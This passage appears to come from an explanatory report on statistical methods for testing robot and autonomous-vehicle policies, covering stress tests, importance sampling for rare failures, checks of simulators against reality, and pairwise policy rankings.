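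The lowest of several estimated success rates tends to be too low, just as the best of several checkpoints tends to look too good. If a policy's true success rate is 70% in each of ten conditions and the evaluator runs 20 trials in each, the lowest observed rate will average about 54%. The evaluator therefore needs to retest the apparent worst condition too.

**Effective robustness** is a system's success rate under shift minus the rate expected from its nominal performance. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, where more accurate systems usually also do better under shift. The evaluator calculates the expected rate by fitting a trend across many systems, often after converting each success rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

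A line fitted to the log-odds of success for the fourteen LIBERO-MAX policies predicts that MolmoAct2 would succeed in about 64.1% of changed runs. It succeeded in 66.9%, so its effective robustness, the difference between the two, is about +2.8 points. HiMem-WAM scores about +3.4, SmolVLA +1.3 and DiT4DiT −5.8. Fitting a straight line to the ordinary percentages instead would put SmolVLA first, at about +5.5. With only fourteen policies, and with SmolVLA far below the rest in nominal success, the ranking depends too much on the choice of line to show which policy is most robust.

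Effective robustness can help researchers find systems that depart from the usual trend. Success under shift is more relevant for choosing a robot, because a robot that fails less often than expected may still fail too often to be useful.

### Difference in differences

A method can improve success under shift simply because it makes the robot better at the task in all conditions. To test whether it gives an extra benefit under shift, the evaluator compares its gain under shift with its gain in nominal conditions:

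D = (new method under shift − baseline under shift) − (new method nominal − baseline nominal)

This is called a difference in differences. For the table above, it is (58 − 50) − (90 − 80), or −2 points. The new method raises the score in both conditions, but by 2 points less under shift.

D can be positive even when a method improves neither nominal success nor success under shift. If a method lowers nominal success by 10 points and leaves success under shift unchanged, D is +10. Evaluators should report both gains alongside D.

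Detecting an extra gain takes many more trials than detecting a simple improvement. Suppose the evaluator has T trials in total and the variance of a single trial's outcome is about σ² in every condition. A simple comparison under shift puts T/2 trials into each of two groups, so the variance of the estimated difference is

σ²/(T/2) + σ²/(T/2) = 4σ²/T

A difference in differences needs four groups, with T/4 trials in each. Its variance is

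4 × σ²/(T/4) = 16σ²/T

The variance is four times as large, so the evaluator needs about four times as many trials in total to detect an effect of the same size. Telling a 60% success rate from 70% takes 712 trials, so detecting an extra gain of 10 points takes roughly 2,850. Detecting an extra gain of 5 points takes more than 11,000.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that cleaned up noisy images before X-VLA used them. On 300 matched cases, it raised the success rate from 40.7% to 47.7% with sensor noise and from 66.7% to 67.0% without the added noise. The gain was 6.7 points larger with the added noise than without it, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 11.3. With the same number of unmatched trials, the margin would have been about 11 points either side instead of 4.5, and the interval would have included zero extra benefit.

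A developer who claims only that a method works better in glare doesn't need this test and can compare the two success rates in glare, using McNemar's test if the trials are paired. To claim that the method specifically makes the robot more robust to glare, the developer also needs the nominal trials.

### What a stress-test score leaves out

An average stress-test score does not account for how often each condition occurs in use. LIBERO-MAX gives its eight changes equal weight, which produces average losses of 13.4 points for MolmoAct2 and 15.3 for HiMem-WAM. Suppose half of the mid-task changes in a factory are camera shifts and the other seven kinds are equally common. MolmoAct2's average loss would rise to about 15.3 points, while HiMem-WAM's would fall to about 8.4 because camera shifts hardly affect it. An operator with records of local conditions can recalculate the score if the evaluator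 publishes results for each condition.

A test can also represent a fault too narrowly and so understate the risk. In LIBERO-RIG, noise in the arm position reported to the policy had almost no effect, but the controller that moved the arm still received the correct position. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot could give both the wrong position. When Cui and colleagues added the noise to the controller's own estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47% with an error of 2 centimetres.

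Many trials do not make up for a limited range of tasks. The LIBERO-RIG average at level 3 comes from 168,000 trials but only 40 tasks. Treating the task as the unit of analysis gives a 95% interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide as the interval from treating every trial as independent.

Success rates also do not measure harm. Zhang and colleagues did not measure safety, so a robot that hit an obstacle but still completed its task could count as a success.

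The most difficult omission is a shift nobody thought to include. Automated search can find unexpected failures under conditions a simulator can represent, but it cannot test a hazard missing from the simulator. Suppose a delivery robot passes tests in rain, fog, darkness and glare, then stops in front of a mirrored shopfront because it mistakes its reflection for another robot. Its earlier scores would still be correct for the conditions tested. Evaluators could add mirrors to the next test, but they could not use the old scores to calculate how often the robot would fail in front of one.

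## How are rare failures found and turned into rates?

Evaluators can simulate everyday use at random to look for failures that nobody thought to put in a stress test. But if failures are rare, this takes many trials, because the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, as in the earlier calculation for road deaths. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule as 10ʳ⁺² random samples for a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ. At one failure per million trials, that means 100 million trials.

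A deliberate search can find a failure in far fewer trials, and one example is often enough for a developer to start fixing the problem. An operator deciding whether to deploy a robot also needs to know how often it will fail, and a method that is very good at finding failures may provide no information about their rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls the search for individual failures falsification and treats estimating failure probabilities as a separate problem.

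### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They tested prototypes in simulation, with simulated pilots following the advice after a few seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

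The search works as follows:

1. The simulator sets up an encounter between two aircraft. A search program controls the disturbances, which here are the pilots' manoeuvres when ACAS X has not told them what to do.
2. At each time step, the program picks a disturbance. The simulator moves the aircraft and reports how likely that disturbance was under a statistical model of real flights.
3. The program receives the logarithm of that likelihood as a reward. At the end of the run, it also receives a bonus for a near collision or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
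4. The program starts again, favouring the choices that earned high rewards but sometimes trying new ones. After 2,000 runs, it returns the run with the highest total reward.

The penalty guides the search before it has found any failures, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. The logarithms steer the search towards likely failures. Suppose a single strong gust with a probability of 1% would push a delivery robot off the kerb, and so would three weaker gusts in a row with a probability of 10% each. The single gust adds ln(0.01), or −4.6, to the score, and the three gusts add 3 × ln(0.1), or −6.9, so the single gust, which is ten times as likely, scores higher. Without the logarithms, the search might return failures that hardly ever happen, such as an oncoming car swerving into the robot's path at the last moment.

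The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none when given the same computing time as the search. In some three-aircraft failures, ACAS X instructed all the aircraft to climb at the same rate, so following the instructions did not separate them. The developers already knew about this and were working on it. Other failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot first manoeuvring against the instruction and then complying.

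The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then looked for manoeuvres that would cause one, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a possible failure.

### Searching for failures in a commercial truck

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a model to generate sequences of errors, keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the truck closest to a collision, and retrains the model on those.

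| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Applying the rule of three to the random runs gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision rate in this scenario, assuming the model of sensor errors is right. The search results do not contradict this bound, because the searches chose errors that would cause collisions.

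Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the nine from diffusion-based sampling, but its collisions tended to follow one pattern and required errors that were much less likely. The nine were more varied and plausible, so they may be more useful to the developers. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

When Warner and colleagues varied the search's settings one at a time for the same truck and scenario, the share of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3% to 100%. The number of failures found therefore depends heavily on the search and cannot serve as the truck's failure rate.

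### Importance sampling

Evaluators can still estimate a failure rate from deliberately dangerous trials if they know how much more often they sampled each scenario than it would naturally occur. Let f(x) be the natural probability of scenario x and q(x) its probability in the test. The importance-sampling estimate from n trials is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ 1[failure in trial i] × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where 1[failure] is 1 if the trial fails and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts in proportion to its weight, f/q. A failure in a scenario that the test made 500 times as common counts for only 1/500 of a failure.

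Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the delivery robot in 0.1% of runs, and the robot hits the cyclist in 20% of those runs and has no other collisions. Its true collision rate is 0.02%, or 20 per 100,000 runs. In 1,000 random runs, the evaluator would have only an 18% chance of seeing any collision.

Now suppose the evaluator makes the cyclist swerve in half of the runs. About 100 of the 1,000 runs end in a collision, and each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. The unweighted share of 10% would be 500 times too high. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.0019%, and random testing would need roughly 555,000 runs to match it.

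This works well because the evaluator knew where the failures were. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van in 0.05% of runs, and the robot also hits 40% of these children. This adds 20 collisions per 100,000 runs, bringing the true rate to 40. The evaluator thinks this hazard is unimportant and includes it in only 0.01% of test runs, so each collision with a child has a weight of 0.0005/0.0001, or 5.

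In about 96% of such tests, the evaluator would see no collision with a child and would estimate a rate near 20 per 100,000, half the true value. Most of the remaining tests would have one such collision, which would add 5/1,000 to the estimate and raise it to about 520 per 100,000, 13 times the true value. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate would be badly wrong.

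*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Evaluators should check whether a few failures account for most of the estimate, as in the example, where one collision with a child would account for 96% of it. However, this check won't reveal a problem in the more common case where the test misses the hazard altogether. If q is zero for a scenario that can cause a failure, even an unlimited number of trials will leave that failure out.

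A broad search beforehand can therefore improve an estimate by revealing hazards that q needs to cover. The search should include ordinary situations as well as exotic ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

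### Accelerated driving tests

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete driving systems in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated a stretch of highway in California with five other cars, whose behaviour they modelled on recordings of real traffic. They then looked for a good q with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts q towards those and repeats. Finally, they drew new simulations from the chosen q to make the estimate.

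In tests of a policy that used laser sensors, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimated rate of 108 per 100,000 for one kind of dangerous event, with a standard error of 9.5. A random test of 1.3 million runs gave 133 per 100,000, with a standard error of 3.2. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, although this was the largest gap in four such comparisons. The weighted estimate may have been too low or its standard error too small.

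The runs used to find q also count toward the total. For this policy, the search used 100 batches of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 runs before the final 100,000. Random testing with all 600,000 runs would have had about half the standard error of importance sampling. For a policy that used camera images, the search took 20,000 runs and the estimate took another 50,000. The standard error for the rarest events was 1.8 per 100,000, compared with about 2.9 for 70,000 random runs. Importance sampling saved runs in that case, but fewer than it would appear to if only the final runs were counted.

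In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger reductions in testing. The cars around the vehicle under test mostly drove naturally, but a neural network occasionally made one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Because most moments of driving carry no information about crashes, the researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, which excluded more than 99% of time steps.

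In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The vehicle crashed in 0.32% of the dangerous tests, about 20,000 times its natural crash rate of 1.58 per 10 million tests. After weighting, the dangerous tests gave a crash rate that matched the natural one. To estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, natural simulation needed 190 million tests and the new method needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. These totals exclude the simulations used to train the network. The natural rate is based on only about 37 crashes, so it can confirm the weighted rate only to within about a third.

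When the network was trained a different way, the test caused many more crashes but underestimated the true crash rate. Choosing between the two versions by how often they made the vehicle crash would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic fed into its software. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that with natural traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests.

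Several of the same researchers have since tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test site with junctions and roundabouts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also uncovered failures the researchers had not anticipated, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed after hearing about them.

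This was a fairly easy test of importance sampling because the system crashed about once every 330 miles. Ordinary random simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, which is practical on a computer. For a system as safe as a human driver, random simulation would need about 33 million miles, so reducing the number of simulated miles would matter much more.

The researchers also ran 14 tests of specific driving skills, and the system passed six. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Like the 18% in the ACAS X study, this figure is not a crash rate, because the testers deliberately included many high-risk cases.

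### When the scenario probabilities are wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between q and f, but it cannot correct an error in f. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a city where cyclists swerve in front of it in 0.5% of runs instead of 0.1%. Its collision rate, ignoring the children, rises from 20 to 100 per 100,000. An evaluator who keeps using the old f will get an estimate near 20, and running more trials will only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong estimate.

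An evaluator who measures how often cyclists swerve in the new city can reuse the old trials. Multiplying each weight by 5 gives the correct rate without new simulations, provided the robot handles each swerve as it did before. But a hazard missing from f is given a natural probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate however often the robot fails. For example, the main experiments by Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road layout but not the weather, so their crash rates would be a poor guide to driving in snow.

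Errors in f can be large when a scenario has many steps, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If an evaluator overestimates the probability of each of 50 steps by 10%, the estimate for the whole sequence is about 117 times the true probability.

Treating successive events as independent can also cause large errors. Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian if its camera misses that person in three frames in a row. If the camera misses 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing three given frames in a row is one in a million. But glare lasts longer than one frame. If 90% of misses are followed by another miss, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, which is 8,100 times higher.

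This concern applies to the truck study, in which Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors whose typical size was the largest permitted, rather than measuring real ones. They argued that a sensor meeting this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. But they scored each time step's error separately, so a real sensor with smaller errors could be more dangerous if those errors persist.

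Large random simulations of ACAS X show how much the results can depend on the assumed encounters. TCAS, the older system it replaces, had near collisions in 0.022% of encounters in one set and 4.1% in another. ACAS X lowered the rate by about 20% in the first set and 54% in the second, but neither percentage applies to every airspace.

Evaluators can check parts of f against real data. Liu and colleagues found that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 recorded in Michigan. This is good evidence that the overall crash rate was realistic for human traffic there, but it does not show how people would react to an autonomous car that brakes unexpectedly.

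Searching for failures depends less on accurate probabilities than estimating their rate does. If f is wrong, the search may rank failures in the wrong order, but a collision it finds can still reveal a real fault. Similarly, O'Kelly and colleagues consider their method most useful when the assumed traffic is accurate, but still able to find dangerous scenarios when that traffic is inaccurate.

### Comparing two systems

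A search for one system's failures finds scenarios that suit that system's weaknesses. Suppose two robots each fail in 10 of 1,000 equally common scenarios, with no failures in common. If the evaluator searches only against robot A and then tests robot B on the ten failures found, robot B looks perfect even though both robots have the same failure rate. The evaluator needs to search against each robot separately.

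Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS using a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two systems side by side and rewards the search when one fails and the other does not. They searched 2,700 encounters for cases where only ACAS X failed, then used the same settings to search 2,700 for cases where only TCAS failed. The searches found 28 near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS.

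These near collisions came from only 10 starting encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If each starting encounter is counted once, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. Like the large random simulations, this result favours ACAS X, but the counts do not measure how much safer it is. The near collisions are mainly useful for showing the developers where ACAS X does worse, as in some encounters where it issued its warning later than TCAS did.

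Both searches also need the same simulation budget, including the simulations used to train the search and tune its settings, since tuning made such a large difference in the truck study. If a developer spends a week tuning the search against a competitor's robot and an hour tuning it against their own, finding fewer failures in their own robot is very weak evidence that it is more robust.

To compare systems' failure rates, the evaluator should estimate each rate by importance sampling with the same target distribution f. Each system can have its own sampling distribution q, because the weights correct for the difference. Suppose the delivery robot has an estimated collision rate of 20 per 100,000 and a modified version has 15, each with a standard error of 1.9. The difference of 5 has a standard error of about 2.7, so it is not quite significant at the 5% level, even though the evaluator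 may have seen more than 100 collisions.

After fixing a failure, developers should keep the scenario that caused it to check that the fault does not return. They should measure improvement on new scenarios, because the fix may work only in cases very similar to those used to design it. This matters most when developers train on the failures they found. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, describes a method that creates dangerous scenes for a particular driving system and then trains the system on them. Testing on those scenes again would mainly show whether the system had learned them.

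The developers should also run a new search on the repaired system, with the same budget, because the repair may have introduced new faults. They may also need a new q. The old one sometimes works, as when Feng and colleagues got an accurate estimate for a second driving model without retraining their test. But if the repaired delivery robot no longer hits cyclists and now fails mostly when children run out, a test that makes a cyclist swerve in half of its runs will miss most of the remaining risk.

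## Do results from a simulator or one laboratory hold elsewhere?

Most of the stress tests and searches for rare failures described so far took place in simulation, so their results help an operator only if a real robot would behave similarly. Results from a real robot in one laboratory may also not hold in another, where the lighting, objects and staff are different. The T-shirt policy failed every trial after the researchers merely rearranged its own laboratory.

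### Success rates, rankings and the effects of shift

A simulator can correctly predict a policy's success rate, the ranking of several policies, or the effect of a particular shift, but still get the other two wrong. The table gives invented success rates for the original delivery robot and the version retrained for glare, in reality and in three simulators.

| | Original, ordinary light | Original, glare | Retrained, ordinary light | Retrained, glare |
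|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 99% | 70% | 97% | 85% |
| Simulator A | 69% | 40% | 67% | 55% |
| Simulator B | 99% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Simulator C | 97% | 72% | 98% | 83% |

Simulator A's scores are all 30 points too low, but it ranks the robots correctly in both kinds of light and shows the right loss from glare. Simulator B's scores are exactly right in ordinary light, but its glare is too mild. It shows the original robot losing 3 points instead of 29, so a developer might decide the robot needed no retraining. Simulator C's scores are all within 2 points of the real ones, but it puts the wrong robot ahead in ordinary light.

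A developer choosing between two policies mainly needs to know how they rank. An operator deciding whether to deploy a robot needs to know its success rate, and anyone claiming that a method improves robustness needs to know how the shift affects performance.

### SIMPLER

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two real robot-arm setups, and used it to test policies trained on real recordings. They aimed to rank the policies correctly and did not expect the simulator to reproduce real success rates.

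The researchers first replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. They then put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated scene and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

To measure agreement with reality, they used two statistics. Pearson correlation shows how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It can swing widely when the policies have similar real success rates, because small chance differences then determine the result. They therefore added a measure of their own, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

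violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV averages each policy's largest violation, so 0 is a perfect score. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or 0.033. If it swaps the last two, MMRV is 0.233. Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake could lead someone to choose a much worse policy.

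Across three groups of tasks and six checkpoints, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation of 0.924. Ranking the checkpoints by their prediction errors on held-out demonstrations gave an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308. This is good evidence that SIMPLER's results could separate weak policies from strong ones, but doing so was fairly easy because one checkpoint came from the very beginning of training.

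A smaller experiment with three policies on drawer tasks shows why rankings and success rates need separate checks. With no matching of appearance, simulated and real success rates differed by 27.2 points on average, and MMRV was 0.087. Adding the photographed background cut the gap to 19.8 points but left MMRV unchanged. With realistic drawer textures as well, the gap was 25.3 points, still smaller than with no matching, but MMRV worsened to 0.142. Matching the arm's appearance too reduced the gap to 13.6 points and MMRV to 0.050, but even this best version would have predicted absolute success rates poorly.

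Li and colleagues also compared the effects of shifts on the real robot and in the simulator. On the real robot, new table surfaces in a solid colour lowered performance by 4% on average and patterned ones by 25%. In the simulator, the drops were 2% and 24%.

The researchers then used the simulator to predict which of two policies, Octo-Base or RT-1-X, would be more sensitive to changes in the real arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base had succeeded in none of its trials with one version of the arm's colouring and in 29.3% with another, while RT-1-X was much less sensitive. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive. This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, but it covers only one kind of shift and two policies.

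### What later tests found

*AutoEval* (2025) describes a system in which a real robot runs trials, scores them and resets the scene with almost no human help. It provided an independent check on the simulator SIMPLER, whose results matched reality well on some tasks, such as opening a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation and often succeeded at the same task on the real robot. The simulator's remaining inaccuracies affect some policies more than others, so a simulator that ranks several policies correctly may still misjudge another.

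Agreement statistics can also be misleadingly high when there are few policies. A simulator that ranked four policies at random would have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on each task and pools 16 combinations of method and task to get a more stable correlation.

But pooling results across tasks can hide errors in how a simulator ranks policies. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real trials on an easy task, and in 20% and 10% on a hard one. If the simulator swaps the two policies' success rates on both tasks, it ranks the worse policy first each time, yet the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.96 because the simulator still reproduces the large difference in success between the tasks. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for individual tasks, which would reveal the ranking error. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real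 Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting Pearson, Spearman and MMRV together.

Developers of newer simulators also usually claim that simulated and real-world tests rank policies similarly. In RoboLab, the set of simulated household tasks, Yang and colleagues tested policies trained only on real recordings, and the best succeeded in 28.0% of trials. They report that RoboLab's results correlate with those of real-world benchmarks. The correlation supports using RoboLab to choose a policy, but does not show that the best one would succeed 28% of the time in a real kitchen.

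### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim, a method that estimates a real success rate from many simulated trials and a few real ones. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator draws a large number of test environments at random from the conditions of interest and builds a simulated copy of each.
2. The policy runs in every simulated copy.
3. The evaluator picks a few of the environments at random and runs the real robot in those.
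4. For each of these pairs, the evaluator subtracts the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's error.
5. Adding this average to the mean simulated score gives the corrected estimate.

If n environments have both a real score Yᵢ and a simulated score fᵢ, and N others have only a simulated score, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) × Σ fᵢ (all environments) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) (paired environments)

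Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds on 70% of 1,060 simulated routes. On 60 of those routes, chosen at random, it succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 68% in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 7 points on these routes, so the corrected estimate for all routes is 70 − 7, or 63%. The real trials alone would give 68%, but the 60 routes appear to be easier than average, because the robot's simulated success rate is higher on them than on the full set.

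The method then calculates a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples. The interval stays valid however bad the simulator is, as long as the environments all come from the same distribution, but a bad simulator makes it wide. With a very large number of simulated trials, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences Y − f between real and simulated scores, so the correction helps only if these differences vary less than the real scores Y. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5.

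In one experiment, a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.7. The average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Badithela and colleagues calculated that this saved more than 25% of the real trials. In a second experiment, with the policy π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was more than 20%.

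The simulator no longer saved any real trials once the hardest of π0's four starting positions was dropped. The policy's average real score rose to 0.983, which left little variation for the simulator to predict, and the correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05. The paired differences had twice the variance of the real scores, so none of the corrected confidence intervals was narrower than the ordinary one. A simulator may therefore save the fewest trials for robots that rarely fail, which also need the most trials to certify.

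Running more simulations does not solve this. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials for π0, the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 real trials.

The requirement that all environments come from one distribution is also hard to meet. The extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. In the second experiment, π0 scored 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. With these averages, the formula gives about 0.778, compared with 0.825 from the real trials alone. If the extra objects are harder, the lower figure is a worse estimate for the real objects.

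For the same reason, a correction measured in ordinary light may be wrong in glare. To measure how much glare harms a robot's performance, an evaluator needs paired real trials in both kinds of light.

### World models as evaluators

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work because somebody has to model the objects and how they move. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions, often as video. The policy receives a generated image as if it came from a camera and chooses an action, and the network then generates the next images. Badithela and colleagues note that such models can create a new scene from text or a picture, but also that they hallucinate and don't yet capture real dynamics well.

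Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They explain that a generated run must end in the same success or failure as a real run would have. If a generated cup sticks to the gripper when a real one would have fallen, the policy looks better than it is.

Two systems rely on people to check whether simulated results hold elsewhere. VeoEval runs policies inside the video model Veo in nominal conditions, in unfamiliar ones and in cases designed to make the robot fail, and a person scores each generated run. In GigaWorld-1, people rate long runs on a four-level scale that combines task success with the realism of the video, and another model is trained to reproduce their ratings. Combining the two in one score makes it harder to tell whether the policy failed or the video was wrong. Without a matching real run, a person can judge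 only whether the outcome looks right.

Unfamiliar conditions are a particular problem because the world model may get worse just as the policy does. Suppose a world model turns a share a of real failures into successes and a share b of real successes into failures. A policy with a real success rate of p will appear to succeed at a rate of

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If the model turns 5% of successes into failures (b) and 10% of failures into successes (a), the original delivery robot's 99% success rate in ordinary light appears as about 94%. Suppose the model has seen little glare and turns half of the failures in glare into successes, while b stays at 5%. The robot's 70% success rate in glare then appears as 81.5%, so the apparent loss from glare is 13 points instead of 29. Checking the model in ordinary light would not have revealed this error.

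Wan and colleagues found that, across all the methods they surveyed, judgements became less credible as they became cheaper and easier to obtain. The SureSim formula works with a world model as well as a physics simulator, so real trials paired with generated ones could correct a world model's results. A world model is better for suggesting what to test than for measuring robustness, unless evaluators have compared generated and real outcomes under the shift in question.

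### RoboArena

Testing on real robots avoids simulator errors, but laboratories define success differently. Abuelsamen found no two papers on robot hands that stated the same criterion, so success rates from different laboratories usually cannot show which policy is better.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing policies only within each laboratory and then combining the results. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, a central server picked two of seven policies at random without revealing which they were. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting conditions, recorded which did better, and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100.

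The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If two policies differ by 1 in ability, for example, the better one wins 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, because a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies provides little evidence of which is better.

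Evaluators collected 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 trials in all. The ranking from the pairwise votes agreed with these full results better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts across 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough to produce a good ranking.

The pairwise votes had an advantage in this check because the full results came from the same tasks, scenes and evaluators. The experiment is good evidence that a small fixed set of tasks can misrank policies that have to work in many settings, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold at an eighth institution. RoboLab's simulated tasks give the ranking a little support. In RoboArena, a version of π0-FAST was the strongest policy, ahead of π0, and in RoboLab a policy called π0-FAST also succeeded more often than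 π0, at 15.5% against 5.0%.

### RoboColosseum

Nguyen and colleagues used a similar design on a much larger scale. Paid operators made the 5,699 comparisons mentioned earlier, working at 124 sites from 17 September to 28 October 2026.

To see whether the rankings depended on the sites, the researchers repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order for a Franka arm and for a two-armed robot called YAM, but only 59% for the SO-101, a low-cost arm. Random rankings would match on 50% of pairs.

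Rankings also varied between types of robot. In the separate test with 100 demonstrations of each task, the researchers ranked five policies by average progress on five tasks per robot.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

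Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings. It is 0 when every policy has the same average rank and 1 when all the rankings are identical. Here W was 0.24. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so these results provide no evidence that a policy's rank on one robot predicts its rank on another.

These results also do not prove that rankings never carry over. The humanoid had a large effect on the result. Without it, W is 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. The humanoid's ranking of the policies depends entirely on partial progress, because no policy completed any of its tasks. Each robot also had its own tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from the tasks.

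The policies' order also changed after training on demonstrations of the test tasks. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five policies in the open comparisons, which allowed no such training, and first after training. Across the three robots used in both tests, only 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order, about what chance would produce. The tests also used different tasks, checkpoints and scores, so training may not explain all the changes. But someone who plans to train a policy for a particular job should compare the candidates after that training.

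Rankings from random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons matched the full ranking on 90% of pairs on average, and reaching 95% took about 4,750 comparisons. When Nguyen and colleagues instead chose the most uncertain pairs to compare next, they reached about 90% after 400 to 500 comparisons. These figures measure agreement with the project's own final ranking, not how well that ranking would predict results at new sites.

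### Control and variety

RoboArena and RoboColosseum both compare policies under matched conditions, which vary from one comparison to the next. If poor lighting at one site lowers both policies' scores by 20 points, the difference between their scores stays the same. Evaluators therefore do not need to reproduce one laboratory's lighting everywhere.

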